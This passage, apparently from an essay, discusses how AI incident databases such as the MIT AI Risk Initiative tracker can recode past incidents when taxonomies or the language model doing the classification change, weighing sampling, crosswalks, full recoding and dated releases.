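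A random sample from each earlier year would avoid that mistake. Coders who reread 50 of the 100 incidents from 2024 would probably find two or three cases of sexual abuse, and could estimate the year's total from that count. This would take half the work of a full recoding, but the cases they didn't reread would still be labelled "fraud".

For a database of one or two thousand incidents, recoding everything seems best, provided the editors also keep the old labels. Crosswalks are more useful for outside figures, such as a police force's annual totals, where researchers can't see the underlying reports.

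### When the model changes too

Recoding old records used to be the least realistic option because it took so much labour, which was also Dewey's main reason for wanting stable numbers. Language models have made it more realistic. Mylius built the tool that classifies the AI Incident Database for MIT's tracker, partly so that people could apply new taxonomies to incidents already coded under old ones. In its April 2025 form, the tool sends a model two requests per incident, one to summarize and classify it and one to rate the severity of its harms. Recoding 1,200 incidents would therefore take only 2,400 requests, and the editors could correct a bad category without leaving years of records coded under it.

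The tool also stores a short reason for each decision, so if a recoding moves an incident from fraud to misinformation, an editor can compare the two reasons.

However, Mylius describes the tool as using "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", which changes with each release. Suppose 20 incidents a year fall on the border between fraud and misinformation. An older model classifies them as misinformation, and its replacement classifies them as fraud. If each incident is coded only when it arrives, recorded fraud will jump by 20 in the year of the switch, even though the taxonomy and the pattern of incidents have stayed the same.

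Running the new model on all the old incidents would remove the jump, but it would also alter figures people have already used. A paper that correctly reported 100 frauds in 2025 would no longer match the database, which would now show 120. New instructions can also change the counts, and the tracker's team has already tested five clarifications to its instructions.

Even rerunning the same model would change about 72 of 1,200 subdomain labels if the model repeated its answers 94% of the time, as the best one did in the tracker's test. Many of those changes would cancel out in the totals, but a researcher studying a small category could still lose some of its cases.

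Some old labels may already have changed. The AI Incident Database's copy of the MIT classifications covers 988 incidents, 42% of them intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's published figures for its tracker imply a total of about 1,220 incidents, 51% of them intentional. If the first 988 kept their labels, nearly nine tenths of the other 230 or so were intentional. That share is very high but possible, since malicious actors account for 57% of the tracker's incidents from 2025, against 35% overall. Using a different model or different instructions could also have changed some of the older labels, and the totals alone can't show whether this happened.

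The safest approach is to treat a new model like a new edition of Dewey. Editors should record the taxonomy version, model version, instructions and date for each label. When they change any of the first three, they should recode the whole database at once, publish the result as a dated release, and keep the previous release available. A paper can then cite the release it used.

Before switching models, the editors could also run both on the same few hundred incidents and publish the difference. If the new model labels 20% more incidents as fraud, readers will know not to take a rise of that size after the switch as a real increase. This comparison wouldn't show which model is right, so the editors would also need a set of incidents that people had coded carefully and that stayed the same across releases. They should save the old model's labels in any case, because once a company withdraws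 a model, outsiders may be unable to run it again.
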